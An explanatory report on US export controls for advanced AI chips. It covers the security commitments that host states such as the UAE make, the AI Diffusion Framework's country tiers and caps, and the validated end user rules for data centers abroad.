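# Security commitments by data-center host states in exchange for advanced AI chips

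## What host states receive and what they promise

Developers train and run large AI models on advanced AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. A country that wants a large AI data center but has no such industry must import them. The United States is currently the main supplier state, meaning a country whose law controls the chips' export, and it can block these imports. Since 2023, US officials have often approved exports only on security conditions. The host state, where the data center is located, gets the chips, and in return its companies, and sometimes its government, promise to guard the hardware, check who uses it, and keep out certain foreign owners and equipment makers.

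An early bargain of this kind involved G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2023 the Biden administration extended its chip controls beyond China to several other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so G42 needed American permission to buy the chips. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) reports that after months of talks, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft, and then received Nvidia chips.

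In January 2025 the administration tried to replace such one-off deals with standard terms under the AI Diffusion Framework, which capped the number of chips most countries could import. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government that aligned its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States could double its cap from about 50,000 advanced chips to 100,000. The next administration never enforced the Framework, but governments have continued to make policy commitments in exchange for chips.

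Hosts accept such terms only while they have no better supplier. Nvidia and Oracle argued in 2025 that American restrictions would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. Biden officials replied that China could not yet export advanced chips in large numbers, and the Carnegie Endowment concluded that American leverage may erode once China can do so.

### How US law reaches a chip in Abu Dhabi

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to a chip even if it is made in Taiwan, put into a server, and installed in a data center in Abu Dhabi without entering the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations.

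Paragraph (h) of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applies the EAR to a foreign-made chip that meets tests of origin, type and destination. A chip meets the origin test if it is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant qualifies if even one of its major components is such a product, and major components include any equipment essential to production, even testing equipment. Since leading chip factories rely on American tools, nearly every advanced chip meets the origin test. To meet the type test, the chip must belong to one of the listed categories of advanced computing items.

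In the November 2024 text, the destination test covered only certain listed countries, plus companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) was in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Framework extended the test worldwide. BIS repealed most of the Framework in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) singles out as a major development.

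U.S. jurisdiction applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a reexport in *§ 734.14 Reexport* as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, such as from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. In-country transfers matter most for data centers. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines one as a change in an item's user or purpose within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without leaving its rack. BIS relied on this idea in November 2026, when it extended its license requirement to data centers that begin serving Chinese-owned customers after the chips arrive. How far the same reasoning covers older deployments is in dispute, and Morrison Foerster calls several of the agency's assertions about them contestable.

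Exporting a chip that is subject to the EAR doesn't always require a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The requirement depends on the item, destination, user and use. BIS sorts destinations into country groups, including D:5 for arms-embargoed countries and A:5 for favored partners. These groups determine which requirements apply and which license exceptions are available. A license exception is a standing permission to ship without applying for a license, provided the shipment meets set conditions.

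BIS raised the UAE's standing as a country but continued to decide about chips buyer by buyer. In July 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS moved the country out of two restrictive groups and into A:5. That move alone would have ended the chip license requirement as BIS then enforced it, so BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name and exempted only approved entities: the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies with their subsidiaries, and two Emirati firms, G42 and its affiliate Core42. The agencies and the American companies also gained easier access to other sensitive goods, from military items to thermal cameras for guarding data centers.

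### Counting computing power

A limit on the number of chips would soon go stale, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. US rules count total processing performance (TPP) instead. To get a chip's TPP, take its peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that became the common yardstick, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

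989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

TPP adds up across chips, so 1,000 H100s, at 15,800 each, total 15.8 million. The November 2026 rule applies when a data center gives barred customers access to more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100 equivalents, or 95 servers of eight chips each. The Framework's basic cap of roughly 50,000 chips per country equals about 790 million TPP. The threshold that now triggers a license is thus about 1.5 percent of what a middle-tier country could once have imported.

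TPP is a crude measure because it leaves out how fast a chip can move data to and from its memory, which often determines how well the chip runs a large model. BIS partly corrects for this in its January 2026 policy on sales to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the policy allows case-by-case review of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200, only if their memory bandwidth is also below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

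### Four things a supplier fears

The simplest risk is physical diversion, in which a host lawfully imports chips and a dealer then ships them to a buyer whom the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have refused. To prevent this, the operator commits to account for every chip, and the host government commits to police its ports and resellers. In the UAE, BIS stations an export control officer who works with the local authorities. Where BIS doubts that such controls work, it reinstates the license requirement. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed one on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing an unacceptable risk of diversion, though American-headquartered companies can avoid it if the exporter or other party making the shipment files reports.

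Customs officers can't stop a barred user from renting chips over a network, because the chips don't move. US officials worried as early as 2023 that Chinese institutions were doing this through foreign cloud services, or were building data centers abroad under shell companies. The safeguard against remote access is the know-your-customer check, in which an operator finds out who its customers are, who owns them and what they run. A promise to carry out these checks is harder to keep than a promise to guard a building, because a customer can lie about its owners and the operator sees mostly paperwork.

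A separate danger is theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever copies the weights has the model, and the copy can't be recovered. This can happen even if the chips stay in place and every customer is legitimate. The matching commitment is a security standard for the site and its staff. According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Framework required approved data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data, along with AI-specific cybersecurity measures and rules on personnel and supply chains. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also placed an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS removed that control in November 2026, so export law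 can now protect weights abroad mainly through conditions on the chips.

Finally, a supplier can lose the whole site. An enemy may destroy it, or the host government may change sides and keep it. The UAE's better treatment in 2026 rests partly on its cooperation with Washington against Iran, and that rivalry makes Emirati data centers plausible targets. An operator can promise little against either risk. A government can offer defense cooperation, limits on foreign ownership and a pledge not to seize the facility, but its pledge offers little protection if it changes sides. The Framework instead limited where companies could place their computing power. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could get blanket approval to build abroad, but, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more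 than 7 percent in any one country outside the circle of 18 close allies. This seems the sounder protection because it limits the damage whatever the host later decides.

### Who makes the promise, and what follows if it is broken

A company makes its commitments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually as a condition of a license or an approval. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the policy on sales to China, calls for customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. One company often cannot vouch for a whole data center, because different companies may own the building, own the chips and run the security. Under the Framework, BIS could require an applicant to collect written assurances from the other companies.

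US law provides penalties for companies that break their commitments, wherever they are based. *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lists civil fines and the loss of eligibility to receive American exports. Fines may be hard to collect abroad, and losing access to the next generation of chips is a heavier threat to a business that depends on them. BIS can also set an expiry date on its approvals, as it did for G42 and Core42, whose approvals lapse automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

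Governments can promise things that companies cannot, such as prosecuting smugglers or changing their own export laws. They mostly do so in political arrangements that they do not intend to be binding under international law. If a host government breaks such a promise, the supplier has no legal claim against it, but has little need for one. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned countries that tolerate evasion that it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. The warning also covers countries that never made any promises.

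The host is in the weaker position. A government that had reorganized its export controls in early 2025 to earn the doubled cap would have had no remedy when Washington dropped the Framework that May. US law also exempts BIS from the usual requirements to give notice of a rule, take comments on it and delay its effect. The UAE's new status took effect on July 10, 2026, four days before its official publication, and BIS could withdraw it just as quickly.

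A treaty obligation binds both sides under international law. The basic rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has not ratified but largely accepts as customary law. A state that breaks a treaty must stop the breach and repair the harm, and it cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. If the breach is serious enough, the other party may suspend or end the treaty. The injured state may also take proportionate countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise be unlawful. It can go to an international court only if both states have accepted that court's jurisdiction.

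A document's title does not determine whether its promises are legally binding or purely political. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude one. Officials who want a purely political arrangement therefore have reason to say so in the text.

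A treaty would add little to a supplier state's means of punishment, because the supplier can already stop shipments at will. The larger change is that the supplier would give up some of that freedom. If it cut off a host's chips without good cause, the host could call that a breach. None of these remedies, whether under a license, an arrangement or a treaty, physically retrieves a chip already running in the host's territory, so the supplier's leverage comes from the chips it has yet to deliver.

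The main dates so far, and one still to come:

- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Framework.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the Framework; the United States and the UAE agree to cooperate on AI.
- November 2025: The Commerce Department authorizes large chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.
- July 2026: BIS moves the UAE into a favored country group and lists the entities that may receive chips without a license.
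- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access by Chinese-owned companies and formally repeals most of the Framework.
- April 2027: The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire unless BIS acts.

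## Deciding which countries may buy chips, and how many

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 is the most complete set of rules any supplier state has written for deciding which countries may buy chips, and how many. It set caps for most countries and specified how to count chips toward them, though no exporter ever had to obey the caps. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text in an online archive of AI laws, contains nearly everything a reader needs to find a country's tier and cap, exclude the chips that do not count, and calculate what remains.

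### Sorting countries into tiers

The Framework required a license for advanced data center chips sent anywhere in the world, including to allies, but relaxed the requirement depending on where the buyer was.

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in the group could import any number of chips for use there under a license exception. Each buyer signed one certificate, promising among other things not to pass the chips to companies based outside the group without permission. A buyer had to send the certificate to BIS only when its total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

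Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Haiti and the Central African Republic. BIS would presumptively deny any license for this tier.

Every other country fell into the middle tier, the only tier with caps. It included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as well as Yemen and Mali.

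BIS applied its country categories to the company as well as to the data center's location. A Chinese-owned firm building in Germany faced the same presumption of denial as a firm in Shanghai. An Emirati firm building in Germany had to apply for a license because it could not use the license exception for allies.

### Counting toward the cap

Each middle-tier country had a single cap of 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s, on its installed base for 2025 through 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve license applications up to that total and refuse them beyond it, so a country that used up its cap in 2025 could get nothing more under ordinary licenses in 2026. Commerce planned to review the caps for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but BIS declined in its published answers to name any figure past 2027.

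A country that bought Nvidia's later B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, instead of the H100 would have reached the cap with about 22,000 chips. Those chips would have provided as much computing power as the H100s the cap allowed. But the cap kept a country's computing power fixed for three years while the largest AI companies were multiplying theirs.

BIS added up only the chips it had licensed to a destination since the start of 2025. Anything that arrived earlier, or that needed no individual license, stayed out of the sum:

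- **Small orders.** Any buyer outside the bottom tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.
- **Chips for approved companies.** A validated end user (VEU), meaning a company that BIS has approved in advance, had an allowance of its own.
- **Chips not meant for data centers.** Powerful gaming cards, for example, moved under a different exception.
- **Chips in transit through industry.** Private manufacturers and warehouses could hold chips on their way to permitted customers elsewhere.

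The small-order rule had some safeguards against abuse. BIS applied the yearly limit at the top of the ownership chain, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. Exporters had to send BIS a signed statement from the buyer and notify it before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or around 200 H100s. But the rule did not limit the number of small buyers in a country. Thirty unrelated companies could import a total of 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than the country's three-year cap, without a license application. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to use this route and thought of the buyers as universities, hospitals and research organizations. A smuggler with thirty front companies could also have used it, at least until BIS noticed the pattern in the notifications.

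For buyers who did need a license, each approval reduced the quantity left for the next applicant. To stop companies from reserving capacity they might never use, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited the license to the quantity ordered. It also opened a public dashboard of the running totals, which was last updated on January 15, 2025, the day the Framework was published.

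### A worked example

An imaginary middle-tier country has ten small buyers, one large local data center operator and one American cloud company that wants to build there. All amounts are in H100 equivalents.

Each small buyer can take 1,700 a year. Over three years that makes 5,100 each and 51,000 for the ten.

The local operator wants far more than that. If it applies for ordinary licenses, it draws on the national cap of 50,000 and competes with every other mid-sized domestic buyer. It can instead become a "national" validated end user, whose purchases would not count against the cap, by meeting a long list of security conditions and getting approval for one country at a time. The allowance for such a company rose each quarter, from 40,000 in early 2025 to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

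The American cloud company would apply to be a "universal" validated end user, a status open only to companies based in top-tier countries. It would have to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, no more than 25 percent in all middle-tier countries together, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. If it owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s, it would have to keep at least 1 million in the United States and could place up to 500,000 across all middle-tier countries, including up to 140,000 in this one. If it already had 400,000 in other middle-tier countries, the 25 percent limit would leave only 100,000 for this one.

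With that limit not yet reached, the country's position at the end of 2027 would look like this:

| Route | Limit | H100 equivalents | Counts toward the national cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small buyers | 26.9 million TPP each per year | 51,000 | No |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP for the country | 50,000 | Yes |
| Local operator, if approved | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 | No |
| American cloud company, if approved | 7 percent of its worldwide total | 140,000 | No |
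| All routes | | 561,000 | |

The national cap governs about 9 percent of what the country could import. The approved companies account for 82 percent, and a second approved local operator would add another 320,000 chips. The Framework's national cap therefore limited what a country's unapproved buyers could import through ordinary licenses, not the country's total imports, and approval was the only way to build anything very large.

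Without the approvals, the local operator and every other licensed buyer must share 50,000 chips, and the country's total falls to 101,000. It is less clear what the American company could do without universal status. One paragraph of the rule gave a presumption of approval to any company based in a top-tier country, while the next put licenses for middle-tier destinations under the cap. BIS's published answers suggest that the cap applied, since they count any licensed chips against the host country.

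### What a government got for signing

The Framework put most of its duties on companies, but it also gave governments a role. Under the regulatory text, the cap could rise by up to 100 percent in return for "government-to-government assurances."

The regulatory text did not define those assurances. The only description of their content is the White House's brief mention of export controls, clean energy and technology security. The rule set out detailed requirements on staff vetting, building standards and audits for companies seeking approval, but it did not specify whether BIS wanted governments to provide a new export control statute, a customs liaison office or a signed statement of intentions, or whether their promises would be binding in international law. The words "up to" also let BIS grant less than a doubling. Signing would not have raised a country's cap by itself, because BIS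 still had to add the country to a list in its regulations.

The doubled cap was probably the smaller part of the offer. Under BIS's guidelines for approved companies, a company from a middle-tier country could become a national validated end user only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" between its government and the United States. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS wrote that it "may" seek such assurances before granting the status. On the stricter reading, the country in the example would have gained 50,000 chips through the higher cap and 320,000 through the local operator's approval by signing. If its government had refused, the country would have kept its original 50,000, but its largest company would have had no way to grow at home.

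This arrangement also made a company's approval depend on its government's conduct. If either government rescinded the arrangement, BIS could revoke the approvals of local companies and, "as appropriate," stop foreign approved companies from operating in the country. This would hurt a host state more than losing an enlarged quota, because it affects data centers that investors have already paid for. A host government that rescinded the arrangement would endanger its own chip supply, whereas the United States would lose some chip sales and whatever cooperation the host had been giving.

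No state seems to have accepted the offer. When BIS issued the rule, the list of countries that had given assurances was blank, and there is no public record of a government joining it in the four months before BIS abandoned the scheme. This is weak evidence about whether governments found the terms acceptable, because four months is a short time to negotiate changes to an export control system, and a new administration that had made no commitment to the rule was in office for all but the first week.

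### The case for the tiers and the case against

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave security reasons for limiting where chips go. In the preamble to the Framework, it cited assessments by US intelligence and homeland security officials that advanced models could help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction, and could support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance. If those assessments are right, it matters which governments can get access to the largest clusters. The White House also had an economic concern, that the United States might "offshore this critical technology" to places with cheap power and willing investors.

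National caps served these aims in ways that checks on individual buyers could not. Screening sometimes fails, and a cap limits the total computing power that can get past it. Companies also knew the limits three years ahead, whereas before they had waited on one license decision at a time. The system also gave foreign firms a reason to improve. The Carnegie Endowment described the separate allowance for approved companies as a move to make foreign firms adopt American standards, including assurances that they would not use the chips for large-scale surveillance.

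The most politically damaging complaint about the rule was that it placed many countries in a lower tier. BIS repeated this complaint when it dropped the rule in May 2025, saying the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status," as quoted by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, the Baltic states and Türkiye, were in the middle tier. Although the United States had promised to defend these countries in a war, it would not sell them more than 50,000 chips without further assurances.

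Defenders argued on quantity that few middle-tier countries were likely to need 50,000 H100s outside the approved routes by 2027, and the White House could point to the small-order exemption, the doubled cap and the 320,000-chip allowance for a trusted local company. The worked example supports them, since it shows that a country that cooperated could build on a very large scale. But this does not address the complaint about rank. The White House described the 18 as places with strong technology protection and industries aligned with American interests, and the regulatory text contained no procedure by which a middle-tier country could show that it had reached the same standard. Its government could get a bigger quota by signing an arrangement, but the country would remain in the middle tier.

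The problem is clearest in the European Union, where 10 of the 27 members were in the top tier and 17 were not, although all of them share a single market. Moving a server from Germany to Poland would have been a reexport under US law and would have needed a license, but goods cross that border without a customs check. Because Germany had no cap, a cap on Poland would have done little to prevent smuggling. It would mainly have stopped law-abiding companies from building openly in Poland.

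National and universal approval both helped Poland less than they might seem to. A Polish operator could seek national approval, but on the stricter reading this required an arrangement between Poland and the United States on export controls. Much of Poland's law on exporting sensitive goods comes from the EU, so the Polish government could not have changed it alone. Companies from the top tier could build in Poland under universal approval, but the 7 percent limit was a share of the chips each company already owned. The cloud company in the example could place 140,000 chips in Poland, while a German company owning 100,000 chips could place 7,000 there. The formula favored the companies that were already largest, in practice a few American firms.

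Biden officials answered the warning that rationed buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers by saying that China had too few chips to export. This was a good answer for 2025 but a weaker defense of a system meant to last, because a government planning data centers over ten years will consider who can supply it in year five as well as in year one. The approved route also made it hard for a country to take American chips for its main operator while keeping a Chinese supplier in reserve, since an applicant had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. The Framework did not last long enough to show whether this would have kept countries close to the United States or driven some of them away.

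The objection to the ranking seems stronger than the objection to the caps. BIS could have put the whole EU in the top tier and kept national caps for the countries where it feared diversion, with very little loss of security.

### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

The Framework took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that ending it would keep the United States ahead in AI. BIS issued guidance on chip diversion the same day. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. In *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a briefing from later that month, the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent interpreted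 the change as a move from broad licensing toward controls aimed at particular risks.

A press release cannot repeal a regulation, so the Framework stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, where it was formally in force but ignored in practice. The release was also inconsistent about the rescission, which Commerce had "announced" according to the web page and "initiated" according to the PDF.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this in November 2025 by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a "rule." The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which then has 60 days to use a fast procedure for rejecting them. Commerce argued that it had only described how it meant to use its discretion while it prepared a proper repeal.

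GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 12, 2026) found that the planned repeal of the Framework was incomplete and so not yet reviewable, but that the non-enforcement policy was final. Commerce had given its staff a definite instruction and had proposed no further step to revise it. The policy also affected outside companies by suspending licensing duties, reports and access to license exceptions that the Framework had created. GAO concluded that the policy was a rule and that Commerce should have sent it to Congress. The decision did not reinstate the Framework, and BIS still did not enforce it.

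In November 2023 BIS had imposed a license requirement on advanced chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China, the buyers both administrations most wanted to keep away from the chips. The Framework then moved this requirement to another section of the regulations. Exporters asked BIS whether the requirement still applied if BIS was ignoring the Framework (Holland & Knight, 2026). In guidance dated May 31, 2026, a year after the press release, BIS (2026) told exporters to go on seeking licenses for such sales, but let genuine data center operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice." A company that had stopped seeking licenses in the meantime because of the press release may have broken the law.

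### The replacement schemes of 2026

BIS tried to write a successor. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it promised to rescind parts of the Framework and issue "a more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI technology abroad. *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News, reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026. That office reviews major rules before agencies publish them. BIS withdrew the rule on March 13, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

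News reports in 2026 described drafts under which the largest orders would have depended on an agreement between governments or on investment in the United States. The reported drafts would have set terms by the size of the order instead of ranking countries, so a Polish buyer and a German buyer of the same number of chips could have faced the same terms. That would have addressed the complaint about second-class allies. BIS withdrew its draft without publishing it, so it is hard to say how closely the text matched the reports.

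Of the two reported conditions, a promise to police resellers or align export controls lowers the risk that chips are diverted, but an investment in the United States does not. A country with weak customs enforcement and a large sovereign wealth fund could still make that investment. If a supplier accepts either condition in place of the other, the richest hosts can invest instead of taking on security duties, and they are also the hosts likely to have the most chips.

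None of these drafts became a general rule. In mid-2026, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) still described the Framework as formally part of the regulations but unenforced. The idea of trading chip volume for commitments continued in deals with the Gulf states, where Washington could negotiate both country by country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally ended the Framework with the interim final rule on remote access, which removed the Framework's implementing regulations and took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) credited the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council in its announcement, so it appears not to have been the rule's main author. The rule preserved the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over chips and the Framework's exception for manufacturers and warehouses.

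The caps no longer apply, and nothing has replaced them. License requirements again depend on the older country groups, plus five countries added by name because of their diversion risk. Poland is in none of those groups, so it is again treated the same as Germany. For countries that do need licenses, BIS has published no limit on how many chips it will license, so a host government can no longer work out from the regulations how many chips it may have and has to ask BIS.

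## Approving a data center: the validated end user rules

The Framework required validated end user status for very large sites in the middle tier. To get it, a company had to accept a long list of security conditions. BIS wrote its first rules for approving data centers in October 2024, three months before the Framework, and rewrote them in January 2025. The rules are probably the fullest public statement of what the United States wants from an AI data center abroad. Most of the conditions bound the company, but it could meet several of them only with its host government's help.

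### The program of October 2024

The validated end user program began as a shortcut for trusted companies in China and India. BIS opened it to data centers through a rule in the Federal Register (2024). An approved data center could receive chips and almost any other controlled equipment it needed, except military, missile and crime-control items. It could be in any country to which exports of advanced chips then required a license, such as the UAE or Saudi Arabia, unless that country was under a US arms embargo.

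According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides on applications. Approving a company takes a unanimous vote, so a single department could block it, while removing a company takes only a majority.

The 2024 rule set no minimum security standard, so a company could not know before applying how good its security had to be. Applicants had to describe their guards, network, staff access rules and cloud settings, and say how much computing power each use would need. The committee then wrote conditions to fit the risks it saw. The rule gave as examples visits by US officials and a ban on selling computing power above certain thresholds to customers from countries of concern.

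The committee would also consider whether the host country had given assurances that the technology would be safe there. A company could not give these assurances itself, so under the rule its national government would have to approach the Commerce and State Departments. BIS expected about ten applications.

### Universal and national approval

In January 2025 BIS split data center approval into a universal and a national version and issued 19 guidelines as the standard for approval, which had been missing. BIS's *Part 748* sets out the procedure, and *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* lists the guidelines.

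Companies based in top-tier countries could apply for universal approval, which covered sites anywhere outside the bottom tier. BIS committed to deciding complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate," and to adding no conditions beyond the published list to the approvals it granted. An approved company had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a data center in a new location.

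Companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier could apply for national approval, one country at a time. BIS set itself no deadline for deciding these applications and could add requirements depending on the location. Unlike an American cloud company, a local operator in the Gulf therefore did not know its terms in advance.

The national allowance started at 40,000 H100 equivalents and grew by 20,000 a quarter until early 2026, then by 50,000 a quarter until it reached 320,000. It limited the total a company could have installed, so a company that had used its full 40,000 in the first quarter could add only 20,000 in the second. Chips that broke, got lost or were resold no longer counted toward the limit. That is sensible for broken hardware, but it also let a company replace a stolen chip without using up any of its allowance.

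An approved company still could not do whatever it liked with the chips. Without further permission, it could not train the most advanced closed models outside the top tier, or rent out computing power for a customer based outside the top tier to do so. The Framework's initial threshold for such models was 10²⁶ training operations. The full national allowance could have reached that number quickly. If 320,000 H100s run at 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, they perform about 1.27 × 10²⁰ operations per second:

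10²⁶ ÷ (1.27 × 10²⁰) ≈ 790,000 seconds, or about nine days

The chips would have been enough for a host country to train its own frontier model, so the training rule was a real restriction. A middle-tier operator running its own site also could not store the weights of such models there, because BIS allowed storage outside the top tier only at sites that top-tier companies owned or operated. Operators could fine-tune these models, using up to a quarter of the original training operations, and could sell access to models running elsewhere. The guidelines did not stop developers from publishing their models' weights.

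The owner of the chips submitted the application. If another company operated them, it needed its own approval.

### What the applicant had to show

**Ownership.** Applicants had to disclose their ownership structure.

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires the applicant first to list every name under which it does business. The January guidelines also applied to the company's parents and subsidiaries, which could have no ties, including joint research, to foreign military and intelligence bodies as US rules define them. The company had to report to BIS any stake or debt held by an entity based in the bottom tier. BIS exempted only holdings under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, and only in companies traded mainly on a top-tier exchange. For a company worth $10 billion, the limit would be $1 million, or 0.01 percent. A company listed in Abu Dhabi had no exemption and would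 have had to report a Chinese fund that owned a single share.

The company gave BIS the physical address of each data center but could ask BIS to publish a corporate address instead. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response. It also had to meet parts of a Defense Department standard for buildings where staff handle secret intelligence.

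In 2024 BIS asked applicants for a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it, and then a report every six months on how each customer was using the chips. The January rules dropped the reports on use and required regular customer lists only from companies with national approval. BIS thus left companies with universal approval, in practice mostly American cloud firms, to screen their own customers. Conditions on customers mattered because ordinary export law barely covered customers who used the chips remotely. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations.

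**Cybersecurity.** An outside assessor had to attest each year that the site met the FedRAMP High controls and nine others. The assessor needed US accreditation and had to have already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High. For the most advanced closed models, the guidelines also limited how fast data could leave. If an interface could send out enough data to copy the weights within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. A model with 500 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up a terabyte, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

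1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is slower than most home internet connections. One person reading a chatbot's answers receives perhaps a few hundred bytes per second, so the restriction would already have applied to an interface serving a few hundred people at once.

**Staff.** The company had to screen everyone with unescorted access. It had to exclude people on US sanctions lists and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a bottom-tier country. People who had worked for private companies based in those countries needed extra vetting. Although the screening considered work history rather than nationality, it could still shut out many candidates in the Gulf, which recruits widely from countries such as Lebanon and Sudan. Both are in the bottom tier because they are under US arms embargoes, so a network engineer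 who had once worked for a Lebanese ministry would have failed.

The supply-chain rules required the company to give up advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, and to stop depending on equipment that the US communications regulator lists as a security risk. The company also had to follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology as if it were a US company. It needed a security plan for chips in transit and a verifiable way to dispose of old ones.

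The rules set these deadlines:

| Duty | Recipient | When |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the site, cybersecurity and staff standards | BIS, by certification in the application | By January 15, 2026 |
| Outside security assessment | Available to BIS | Every year |
| Notice of moving chips between countries (universal only) | BIS | 60 days before |
| Report of theft, loss or tampering in transit | BIS | Within 30 days |
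| Inventory, with a customer list for national approvals | BIS | July 15 and January 15 |
| Account of chips at each facility | BIS and other agencies | February 1 and August 1 |
| Records of compliance | Kept by the company, open to BIS | For five years |

Finally, the company had to open its records and buildings to US officials on request. The committee could also ask for a visit before approving anything.

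### Where the host government has to act

A company's promise to let US officials inspect its data center is of little use unless the host government also promises to allow the inspections. International law bars one state's officials from carrying out inspections on another's territory without that state's consent, and a host can block a visit by refusing visas.

Staff screening raises a similar difficulty. A company can ask applicants where they have worked, but it cannot easily find out whether one of them served in a foreign intelligence agency, which the host's security services may know. Local privacy or employment law may also bar the company from collecting such information, rejecting someone because of a past employer, or showing personnel files to BIS. Only the host government can change those laws or grant an exception.

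The guidelines required "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips." But a company cannot lawfully use the guards and locks that protect against theft to keep out police with a court order. A national security law can also force a company to hand over its passwords, even if it logs every access to its systems and keeps model weights on separate machines. None of the 19 guidelines required the host government to keep its own officials out, and BIS could not have imposed that requirement on a government through a company's application.

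The rules could also restrict the host's own agencies. The company had to ensure that its chips did not support censorship or unlawful surveillance, and BIS could name further military and intelligence bodies that it must not serve. The rules did not limit these bodies to third countries, so a host might have had to accept that Washington could bar its intelligence service from a data center in its own territory. Few governments would agree to that in writing, and a local operator could not enforce it against them.

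The committee also considered factors that a company could not influence, such as the host country's export controls and its security agreements with other countries.

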